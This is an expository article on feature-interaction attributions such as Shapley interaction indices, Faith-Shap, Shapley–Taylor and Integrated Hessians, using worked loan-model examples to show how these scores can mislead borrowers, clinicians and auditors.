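# Feature-interaction attributions as transparency tools in high-stakes AI decisions

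## What feature interactions are and why they are offered to non-specialists

A feature is an input to a machine-learning model, such as an entry in a loan application, a measurement from a patient or a word in a review. A feature interaction is the part of the model's output that depends on two or more features jointly, so no sum of their separate effects can reproduce it. A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a particular output, and a feature-interaction attribution adds scores for pairs or larger sets of features. Researchers developed both kinds of score to explain models whose inner workings nobody can read directly. Some recommend interaction scores for people without technical training, who might include a refused borrower, a doctor, an analyst reviewing a suspicious payment or an official checking a lender's conduct. These people need scores that match the model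 and that they can use, and a sound mathematical definition does not guarantee either.

The idea of feature interactions is much older than machine learning. In their survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) trace it to agricultural research at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in 1843, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran trials covering every combination of the factors under study. Their modern example is the phrase "not good". The word "good" normally pushes a model of film reviews towards a positive verdict, but after "not" it pushes the other way, so its effect depends on the word before it.

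The survey defines two features as interacting in a function f if no pair of functions g and h satisfies f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂). A model of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ therefore has no interaction, and adding a term w₃x₁x₂ creates one. Interaction in this sense is a property of the model, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) distinguishes it from correlation between the inputs. Short credit histories and high card balances might occur together in most loan applications and still contribute separately to the model's output. They might also rarely occur together but interact strongly when they do.

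### Models, baselines and Shapley values

A model here is a function f that takes n features and returns a number. In the loan example below, that number is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the borrower defaults divided by the probability that the borrower repays. Adding 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 55.

To measure what a feature contributes, an analyst compares the model's output with the feature and without it. Most models cannot accept a blank entry, so the analyst has to put something in its place. That substitute is the baseline. In lending it can be the profile of an approved applicant. It can also be a distribution: the analyst draws many rows from the training data, fills the gap from each in turn and averages the outputs. A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's own values while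 all the others take baseline values. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. With a single baseline profile b, it is

v(S) = f(the applicant's values for features in S, the values from b for all the others)

The value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is then the output for the baseline profile, and the value of the set of all features, v(N), is the output for the real applicant. An explanation divides up the difference between these two outputs.

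The commonest way to divide it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. Start from the baseline and switch the features over to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the output moves when each feature arrives. The movement depends on which features arrived earlier, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and average. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

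φ(i) = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every coalition T that lacks i, and t is the number of features in T. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of T come before it. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅). This makes the result an additive explanation: one number per feature, summing to the difference under explanation. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method for tabular data, applies this idea to model outputs.

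For a pair of features i and j, the basic measure of interaction is the second difference:

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

Regrouping the terms gives [v({i, j}) − v({j})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)], which is the effect of i when j is present minus the effect of i when j is absent. If the two effects are equal, the result is zero and the features do not interact. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely cited software package for such scores, gives the usual interpretation: a positive value indicates synergy, a negative value redundancy, and zero independence. The same calculation works with other features already switched over, and the result can depend on which features those are. Different interaction indices average these results in different ways.

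The second difference generalises to sets of any size as the Möbius coefficient, the effect that remains for a set of features after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. The Shapley value splits each such effect equally among the features in the set, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell how much of a feature's score came from each effect.

### A loan model with a joint effect

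*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small credit example. The paper applies the example to the reasons a lender states in a refusal notice and does not compute interaction scores, but the calculation is short. An applicant has four adverse factors: a short credit history, high utilization (large card balances relative to the credit limits), a delinquency and several recent inquiries from other lenders. The delinquency adds 3 to the log-odds of default and the inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilization together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. With the baseline output set to zero, the applicant's total is 9.5.

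In half of all orders, the short history is added after high utilization, completes the pair and is credited with the full 4 points. In the other half, it is added before high utilization and is credited with 0. Its Shapley value is the average, 2, and by symmetry high utilization also gets 2. The additive explanation therefore gives 2 to each of these factors, 3 to the delinquency and 2.5 to the remaining factor. The sum is right, but a borrower would probably take it to mean that the short history accounts for only 2 points and that the delinquency is the largest problem. Correcting the short history alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting the delinquency would. An interaction explanation of order 2, which can score pairs as well as single features, gives the pair 4, its two members 0 each, and the other factors 3 and 2.5 as before.

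Under a different rule, either of the first two factors is enough to trigger the penalty of 4, and having both adds nothing. Whichever factor is added first is assigned 4 and the other 0, so each again averages 2.

| | Penalty needs both factors | Either factor triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither factor | 0 | 0 |
| Output with short history only | 0 | 4 |
| Output with high utilization only | 0 | 4 |
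| Output with both | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values of the two factors | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Single effects in the interaction explanation | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Interaction score of the pair | 4 | −4 |
| Reduction from correcting one factor | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction from correcting both | 4 | 4 |

The two rules produce identical additive explanations but call for different advice. Under the original rule, the applicant can fix whichever factor is easier, while under the changed rule the applicant has to fix both to change the outcome. The interaction explanation shows which rule applies, and this is the best argument for showing it to anyone.

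It also introduces a number that is easy to misread. A score of −4 beside "short history and high utilization" means that the effects of the two features overlap. Their single effects of 4 and 4 count the same penalty twice, and the −4 removes the duplicate (4 + 4 − 4 = 4). A borrower who sees the −4 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the combination works in their favour.

Even that reading does not always hold. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that a negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off, and that the pair score alone does not distinguish the two. The loan model can show both. We can return to the original rule and compare a different applicant, who has a short history but low utilization, with an approved borrower who has a long history and high utilization. Changing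 only the borrower's history to match the applicant's completes the damaging pair and adds 4. Changing only the utilization adds nothing, and changing both also adds nothing, because low utilization breaks the pair. The second difference is 0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4, and this time the low utilization does protect the applicant.

A careful reader could tell the two cases apart by their single effects, which are 4 and 4 for overlap and 4 and 0 for protection. Oh's experiments support this. Interaction values alone were never enough to distinguish substitution from switching off, but a labelling rule that combined Shapley interaction values with the attributions of the remaining features identified how a feature acted with an overall accuracy of 0.88 to 0.91. Readers can therefore recover the information, but a display of raw scores leaves them to make the further inference themselves.

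Whether two factors interact also depends on the output scale. In the loan model, delinquency and inquiries do not interact in log-odds, because their contributions add. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −6, a default probability of about 0.2 per cent. Delinquency alone raises the probability to 4.7 per cent, inquiries alone to 2.9 per cent, and the two together to 37.8 per cent. In probability, then, they have an interaction of about 30 percentage points. Both scales are valid. The lending procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine works in log-odds, whereas Oh explains the predicted probability of a class. But lay readers will usually think in probabilities, so they can be misled by a statement that two factors "act separately" if it is true only of the log-odds.

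The example uses made-up numbers, but Oh's results suggest that real models also contain more than a few interactions worth reporting, at least for tabular data. Across eight real datasets and six families of models, Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values. In 45 to 57 per cent of these pairs, the two features received different labels, such as acting alone, acting more strongly in combination or duplicating other features. The percentages are a rough guide because the labels come from Oh's own method and depend on its thresholds. In one model, trained to predict medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its additional effect in combination with other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

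### What proponents claim

Tsang, Enouen and Liu argue that modern models perform well partly because of interactions, so any complete explanation of their decisions must include them. The developers of SPEX, a method that searches for interactions in the inputs of large language models, argue similarly. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), a blog post about the method, states that any interpretability method checked against reality must capture influential interactions. *SPEX* (2025) links this to high-stakes use, where language models need trustworthy explanations "to aid in responsible decision-making".

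The most accessible version of the proponents' argument uses house prices. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, part of the documentation for the shapiq software package, compares two otherwise similar Californian houses near the ocean, one close to San Francisco at $454,000 and one far from any major centre at $210,000. Longitude alone captures distance from the sea, but identifying San Francisco requires both longitude and latitude. Shapley values give both coordinates a positive score and do not show how much of either score is individual. In the order-2 explanation, latitude's own contribution vanishes and a joint contribution with longitude appears. The developers say that people can read the new scores just as they already read SHAP values, with more information. The −4 in the loan example is a reason to doubt that, because a negative pair score, unlike a negative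 single-feature score, need not mean that the features lowered the output relative to the baseline.

They also acknowledge that including more interactions yields more insight but makes the explanation harder to interpret, and that the right balance depends on the user's goals. A model with 20 features has 20 single-feature scores, 210 scores up to order 2 and 1,350 up to order 3. Many may be zero or close to it, and a designer can show only the largest, but somebody then has to decide what to leave out.

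In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced a method called Archipelago. They write in their broader impact statement that both machine-learning practitioners and "audiences without background expertise" can use Archipelago's explanations. They also name overdependence on the method as its societal risk and advise users to consider other explanation methods as well.

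The Archipelago paper had already identified the difficulty with signs, using the example of a negative film review that contains the words "bad" and "awful". Each word alone is enough to turn the verdict negative, so the second difference for the pair is positive, and a display based on it would colour both words as praise. The paper calls such scores uninterpretable as attributions. Archipelago uses the second difference only to detect which features interact, squaring it to remove the sign, and then scores the detected set by its total effect, v(S) − v(∅). This gives "bad, awful" the negative score that a reader expects. In the loan model, though, the pair's total effect is 4 under both rules, so the score loses the distinction that made interactions worth reporting, and the applicant again cannot tell whether one correction would be enough.

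The Archipelago paper supports its case for interpretability by showing that the method's scores agree with human labels. On film reviews, its scores for phrases had a correlation of 0.836 with people's sentiment ratings of those phrases, compared with 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor index, a rival interaction score. This supports the claim that the method's outputs look sensible, but it does not show whether people without background expertise would understand the model any better after seeing the display. Agreement with human intuition is also an uncertain guide when the model may be doing something unintuitive.

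The following year, Tsang was more cautious in a survey written with Enouen and Liu. They described interactions among many features as often difficult to visualize and understand, invited user-experience researchers to study how best to convey them, and called for "advanced user studies". Designers since then have not always started with the needs of lay users. The requirements for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualizing interactions, came from a literature review and discussions with three machine-learning experts, ranging from a graduate student to a professor. The leading requirement is that experts be able to understand the interactions.

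*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a related doubt about SPEX, which researchers had tested on questions that require facts from several documents. Human annotators had marked the supporting evidence as a flat set of words, whereas SPEX returns logical combinations of words. The paper describes a "persistent semantic gap" in the method and questions whether its output fits the way people annotate evidence. Overlap between the two can show that SPEX found the right words, but it gives little indication of whether people think of evidence in such combinations.

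### Who would use the scores, and for what

People use explanations for different purposes, so the joint effect in the loan model would matter to them in different ways.

The applicant has the most direct interest. Shanklin and colleagues note that American refusal notices are meant partly to help consumers see where an application fell short, improve it and correct errors in the record. To improve an application, the applicant has to know which changes would make a difference and whether one change is enough. Contesting a decision may require less information, since an explanation that points to a disputable entry may be useful for a complaint even if it is useless for planning a second application. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, some expert participants found ordinary single-feature SHAP explanations confusing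 or possibly misleading, yet one remarked that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

A clinician deciding whether to rely on a model's diagnosis needs to check that it rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation could lead a doctor to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. For example, if a symptom matters only alongside a particular test result, a doctor could easily misread its role when the explanation reports just one score for each.

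Fraud and credit analysts work under time pressure, and the model is one of several inputs they use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations, observes that model outputs in such settings are rarely the final decision. The analyst has to judge whether to trust each alert, which means noticing when the model is wrong.

Auditors and regulators have to establish whether a lender's stated reasons match what its model did, and whether a protected characteristic influenced the result. Interactions could matter a great deal here, because a feature with no effect of its own may still change how the model treats another. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, lists three uses in which a plausible but inaccurate explanation does specific harm: contesting adverse decisions, auditing fairness and meeting disclosure duties. Developers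 also use explanations, often to find a spurious feature that a model has learned to rely on, but they can test a suspicion by rerunning the model, whereas a refused borrower usually has only the explanation.

### Three tests for interaction scores

Interaction scores are suitable for these uses only if they are faithful to the model, remain stable under reasonable changes of baseline, and improve people's understanding or decisions.

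Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. In the loan example, anyone can check the explanation against the rule. With a neural network, evaluators have to infer faithfulness from the model's responses to altered inputs, which they can do in several ways. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless readers know which measure was used.

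The baseline test matters because a lender can defensibly compare a refused applicant either with someone who only just qualified or with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make the general point that the choice of background distribution defines the quantity that the analyst is estimating. If a feature pair's score changes sign between two defensible baselines, each score may be correct for its own comparison, but an applicant who receives only one has no way of knowing that the other exists.

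The human test needs an outcome that someone can score as right or wrong, such as whether a reader correctly predicts the model's response to a changed application or whether an analyst catches more of the model's errors. Whether people feel better informed is a poor substitute for such an outcome. Across 3,735 instances of people working with a model, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found that single-feature Shapley explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance.

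## How interaction indices divide a joint effect, and where they disagree

In the loan model, the largest joint effect involved two factors, so pair scores could represent it. Many models combine more features. If a model adds a penalty only when four factors occur together and the explanation stops at pairs, the penalty still has to appear somewhere in the scores, and an interaction index is the rule that determines where. Common indices differ, and even when calculated correctly, they can give the same pair of features opposite signs for the same model and baseline.

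### The complete decomposition

The Möbius coefficient of a set S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − t) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself, and s and t are the numbers of features in S and T. For a single feature, this is the effect of adding it to the baseline, and for a pair it is the second difference.

Adding up the coefficients of all the sets inside a coalition gives the model's output for that coalition, so the decomposition loses no information. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses it to divide the change in a loan applicant's score when several entries in the application improve. But the decomposition can be very long, because a model with 20 features has 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and each can have its own coefficient. An interaction index compresses these coefficients into scores for small sets only, usually single features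 and pairs.

### What each index keeps and gives up

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from four axioms that the Shapley value satisfies and that extend naturally to interactions. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Symmetry means that features with identical effects on the output get identical scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any set containing a feature that never changes the output. Efficiency requires all the scores in the explanation to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference being explained.

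For single-feature scores, only the Shapley value has all four properties. Once the explanation includes pairs, many indices have them, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that requiring efficiency no longer identifies a unique index. Each research group has therefore added its own requirement.

All the indices below start from the second difference, measured with a coalition T of other features already present:

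D(i, j | T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Larger sets have a corresponding alternating sum, D(S | T).

**The Shapley interaction index**, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, averages these differences as follows:

I(S) = Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] × D(S | T)

The sum runs over every coalition T that shares no feature with S. The weights come from a random ordering in which the features of S are treated as one block and shuffled with the remaining features. D is calculated at the set of features that come before the block, and the index is the average over all shuffles. Its extra requirement is the recursive axiom, under which the score of a pair i and j must equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent.

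This index leaves the single-feature scores as ordinary Shapley values. Those already add up to the whole difference, so adding the pair scores generally violates efficiency. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found that this can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs.

**n-Shapley values** repair the total. At order 2 they keep the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and reduce each single score:

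single score of i = φ(i) − ½ × (sum of the scores of all pairs that contain i)

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves the same relation in the other direction, with a feature's Shapley value equal to its single score plus half the sum of its pair scores. The explanation is efficient again, but its single scores are no longer the Shapley values that SHAP users know.

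**The Shapley–Taylor index** depends on the order k at which the explanation stops. Sets smaller than k receive their Möbius coefficients unchanged. Sets of exactly k features receive

(k / n) × Σ D(S | T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At order 2 this amounts to shuffling all the features separately and calculating D for a pair at the features that precede both of its members. The extra requirement is the interaction distribution axiom, which forbids any part of a larger joint effect from entering the scores of sets below the top order. The top order then has to absorb all of it. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this "reductive", since a pair score can contain effects that belong to much larger sets, and they point out that raising k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. Even their construction is one of a family. *Unifying Attribution-Based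 Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that weighting some shuffles more heavily than others also preserves efficiency, though in general it breaks symmetry.

**The Faithful Shapley index**, or Faith-Shap, treats the explanation as an approximation to the model. For every coalition, add up the scores of all the single features and pairs inside it, and compare the sum with the model's real output. Faith-Shap picks the scores that minimise the weighted total of the squared errors. A coalition of s features has a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], and the fit has to be exact for the empty and the full coalition. The solution is

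E(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k − s) × [s / (k + s)] × C(k, s) × Σ [C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s)] × a(T)

where the sum covers every T that contains S and has more than k features. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, describe this as the Möbius coefficient plus a correction term. The correction spreads the effects that are too large for the explanation over the sets that it does include. Faith-Shap keeps all four basic axioms and gives up both the recursive and the interaction distribution axiom.

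| | Efficient? | Meaning of a single score at order 2 | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | Ordinary Shapley value | Recursive axiom |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | Shapley value minus half the feature's pair scores | Correction to restore the total |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Effect of adding the feature to the baseline | Interaction distribution axiom |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Coefficient in the best-fitting approximation | Best weighted fit to all coalitions |

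All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Developers can also choose from others: the software method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) can compute up to ten indices.

### Four factors in an explanation that stops at pairs

Suppose a lender's model adds 6 to the log-odds of default when an applicant has a short history, high utilization, a delinquency and several recent inquiries, and adds nothing if any of the four is missing. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is that of the full set, which is 6. Each factor has a Shapley value of 6 / 4 = 1.5.

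The Shapley interaction index treats each pair as a single block and shuffles it with the two other factors. The pair completes the set only if its block comes last, which happens in a third of the shuffles, so every pair scores 6 / 3 = 2. Each factor belongs to three pairs, so its n-Shapley score is 1.5 − ½ × (2 + 2 + 2) = −1.5.

Under Shapley–Taylor, a pair gets credit only when its members are the last two in a shuffle of the four separate factors. This happens in one shuffle in six, so every pair scores 6 × (1/6) = 1. Every single factor scores 0 because none adds anything to the baseline alone. The Faith-Shap formula gives each pair 6 × (2/4) × (3/5) = 1.8 and each single factor −6 × (1/3) × 2 × (3/10) = −1.2.

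| | n-Shapley | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 single factors | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | |
| Each of the 6 pairs | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | |
| Sum of all scores | −6 + 12 = 6 | −4.8 + 10.8 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |
| Implied output with one factor present | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Implied output with two factors present | −1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Implied output with three factors present | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 |

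All three explanations pass the efficiency check. In the model, a delinquency alone leaves the risk of default unchanged, and removing it from this application takes away the full 6 points. But an applicant who takes the n-Shapley or Faith-Shap scores at face value would conclude that the delinquency alone lowered the risk.

The negative scores result from how each index divides the effect. In n-Shapley, the six pair scores add up to 12, but the whole effect is only 6, so the single-factor scores must add up to −6. In Faith-Shap, the negative scores come from fitting an approximation. No set of single and pair scores can stay at zero for up to three factors and then jump to 6, so the best approximation starts below zero and curves upwards. By Faith-Shap's own weights, its total squared error is 4.95, against 5.25 for n-Shapley and 9.75 for Shapley–Taylor. Shapley–Taylor has the most sensible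 single scores but the worst fit, mainly because it implies an output of 3 when only three factors are present.

None of the three indices directly gives the number most useful to the applicant, which is the effect of correcting one factor. To predict it, a reader has to add the factor's single score to its three pair scores. This gives 4.5 for n-Shapley, 4.2 for Faith-Shap and 3 for Shapley–Taylor, while the true effect is 6.

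The distortion depends on how many features take part. For a joint effect of size 1 among t features, where t is at least 2, the order-2 formulas simplify to these shares:

| | Share of each single feature | Share of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | 1/t − 1/2 | 1 / (t − 1) |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2) / [t(t + 1)] | 6 / [t(t + 1)] |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 / [t(t − 1)] |

With two features, all three indices assign the whole effect to the pair and none to its individual members. With three, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap still agree, but both give each member a score of −1/6. As the number of features t grows, each member's n-Shapley score approaches minus one half of the effect, while its Faith-Shap score moves back towards zero.

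Allowing larger sets in the explanation does not steadily improve the scores either. If the lender raises the order of Faith-Shap from 2 to 3 in the four-factor example, each group of three factors scores 3, each pair changes from 1.8 to −1.2, and each single factor changes from −1.2 to 0.3. The total is still 12 − 7.2 + 1.2 = 6, but every single-factor and pair score has changed sign, although the model and the applicant are the same. Shapley–Taylor is more predictable, giving 1.5 to each group of three and 0 to every smaller set at order 3. The indices agree only at order 4, where they give a single score of 6 to the whole set.

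This example favours Shapley–Taylor, at least for a reader who wants to know what each factor does alone. Tsai and colleagues chose examples that favour Faith-Shap. In one, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so the whole group produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the stated contribution and friction. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody produces anything alone, and splits the 5.5 units among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, which suggests that people help each other, even though each pair's friction reduces output. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

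If friction doubles to 0.2 per pair, the whole group produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, even though a group of five would still produce 3 units. This is a serious failure for an explanation meant to describe the model. The Faith-Shap score of 0.95 can mislead too, because someone who reads it as the output of one person working alone is wrong by almost the whole amount.

The two examples lead to different conclusions because "the effect of this feature" can mean its effect when added to the baseline or its typical effect when other features are present. A refused applicant usually wants to know a third effect, that of removing the feature from the application as it stands. The label "contribution" doesn't distinguish between these, so an explanation for lay readers would have to specify which one a score represents.

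### Leakage and directional scores

For neural networks, many analysts use integrated gradients instead of Shapley values. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. Janizek and colleagues extended it to interactions in 2021 with Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients again to the resulting scores to measure how much each feature contributed to every feature's score, including its own.

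Baniecki and colleagues use the function f = x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zero, to show what can go wrong. The first term depends only on x₁. The second term, J = x₁x₂², is a pure interaction, since it vanishes if either input is zero. The first round gives x₁ a score of x₁ + J/3 and x₂ a score of 2J/3. The second round splits these scores again, and x₁ contributes x₁ + J/9 to its own score while x₂ contributes 4J/9 to its own. The remaining 4J/9 appears as interaction, so five ninths of the joint effect is counted in the individual scores.

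With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 10 and J is 9:

| | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Changing x₂ from 0 to 3 while x₁ stays at zero does not change the output, yet a reader of the Integrated Hessians scores would think that x₂ is worth 4 by itself. The scores still sum to 10, so the efficiency check again does not reveal the problem. The negative single scores in the four-factor example have a different cause. n-Shapley and Faith-Shap distort single scores only when a joint effect involves more features than the explanation can represent, so they give the correct answer on this two-feature function. Integrated Hessians distorts single scores even when the explanation can represent the whole interaction.

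As a remedy, Baniecki and colleagues propose directional scores, which they call meta-attributions. To explain the score of feature i, they keep i present, switch on the other features in every possible order, and record how much i's score changes when each one is added. The average change from adding j is the influence of j on i. The individual effect of i is its score with all other features at baseline. The individual effect and the influences always add up to the original score of i.

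In the numerical example, applying the method to integrated gradients divides x₁'s score of 4 into 1 from x₁ itself and 3 from x₂. It attributes all of x₂'s score of 6 to x₁, which means that x₂ matters only because of x₁. Someone who already has an ordinary attribution display could use this method to select one feature and see which others its score depends on, without looking through every pair.

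The direction deserves less trust. The influences of 3 and 6 are unequal because integrated gradients gives more credit to the squared input. Starting from Shapley values instead makes both influences 4.5, and Baniecki and colleagues note that the Shapley version is symmetric by design. They also prove that its two directions add up to the Shapley–Taylor pair score, so each is half of that score. Starting from a third method, the gradient multiplied by the input, gives 9 and 18. A lay reader could easily take an arrow from x₁ to x₂ as a causal claim, but its size depends on the choice of attribution method. For decision trees, whose outputs move in steps and have no useful gradients, the Shapley version is the natural choice, and its arrows add no information about direction.

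Belahcen and Mussard also question splitting a joint effect equally. In their loan example, an applicant gains a checking account and clears a poor credit history, and the two changes have a joint effect on the score. The Shapley value assigns half of this joint effect to each change. They argue that the account should get a larger share if the benefit starts only once the account exists. Their method divides each change into small steps, and in this example it moves 7.4 per cent of the total score change from one feature to the other. On a German credit dataset, it changed the priority ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases.

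Such a ranking could help someone decide what to fix first, but it rests on a debatable idea of credit, since neither change produces the joint benefit without the other. The method also needs values between the start and end of each change. A yes-or-no entry has no intermediate values, so the method uses a mixture of the model's outputs at the two ends instead, and the resulting shares partly reflect that mixture.

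### What the impossibility theorems cover

Interaction scores might seem to avoid the known limits of single-feature attribution. The best-known limit comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The paper considers a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in a feature from its current value, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output.

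The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than above. It requires only that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. The baseline must also put some weight outside the range of values that the user is asking about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

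Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for guessing the model's local behaviour from the scores can do better than tossing a coin, because its specificity can never exceed 1 minus its sensitivity. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, each in the worst case over all the models in the class.

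A model with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant uses 60 per cent of their credit limit and the baseline is 20 per cent. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 60 per cent minus the output at 20 per cent. Two models that both output 0 at 20 per cent and 2 at 60 per cent therefore both give utilization a score of 2. But if the first model's output rises with utilization near 60 per cent and the second's falls, paying off a small part of the balance reduces the estimated risk in the first model and increases it in the second. The proof generalises this example by changing the model away from the applicant's position, so that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

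The paper also looks at averages, since a worst-case result can be irrelevant if the worst cases never occur. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the score and the true local slope had different signs at least a quarter of the time. The experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. In almost all of the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at finding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that look only at how the model behaves on inputs very similar to the applicant's sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

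Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for methods that give one score per feature, but their counterexamples also show a limit of pair scores. The counterexamples are all sums of one-feature functions, so their features do not interact. If the value function fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give every pair in such a model a score of zero and every single feature its ordinary Shapley value. Two of these models with the same single-feature scores therefore have the same interaction explanations as well. Adding pair scores cannot exempt a method from the theorem, because the missing information is how the model's output changes as a single feature moves between its baseline and its present value.

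Interaction scores help show what happens if a feature returns all the way to its baseline value. The effect is the sum of all the Möbius coefficients that involve the feature. Single-feature Shapley values do not determine that sum, as the two loan rules in the previous section showed, but an interaction explanation of sufficient order does. A lender could use one to support the statement "without the delinquency, the score would have been 3 points lower", but not the advice "reduce your utilization by five points". For such advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether the output responds to small changes across ten features, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

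*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, this one for correlated features. Single-feature scores cannot represent certain very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. The paper presents this as bleaker than the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as a limit on explaining complex models. That description understates the earlier theorem, whose counterexamples can be piecewise linear functions with only a few pieces. The positive result in *Sum-of-Parts* supports giving a group one score for its total effect, but it does not show that splitting that effect into single and pair scores would work.

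When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can differ in which one matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of single features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete. The core proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The instability comes from having several acceptable models, so adding pair scores to the same single-feature ranking would not remove it.

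### When an explanation of limited order is exact

Proponents can fairly reply to the four-factor example that the explanation is exact if the model has no interactions above the chosen order, because nothing is left over to divide. Kim and Lee state this for Faith-Shap, which then reproduces the model's output for every coalition. The same follows from the formulas for n-Shapley and Shapley–Taylor, whose scores also reduce to the Möbius coefficients. The original loan model has no interactions above order 2, so all three efficient indices give it the same scores at that order.

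The condition is easy to break. The example of the 11 workers does not have order 2, although Tsai and colleagues describe it that way, and this is why the indices disagree about it. It would have order 2 without the rule that a lone worker produces nothing. Each person would then have a coefficient of 1, each pair a coefficient of −0.1, and every index would return exactly those numbers. That rule changes the coefficients to 0 for each person and 1.9 for each pair, and it gives every group of three a coefficient of −3.

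Whether anyone can check the condition depends on the model. If the model is a formula with only single features and products of two features, reading the formula is enough. For tree models, Thies and colleagues show that a set of features has no interaction unless all of them occur on one path from the root to a leaf. So if no path in any of a lender's trees tests more than two different features, the model has order 2 at most. Trees with six different features on a path may contain six-way interactions, but the lender can calculate the coefficients exactly and see whether they are large.

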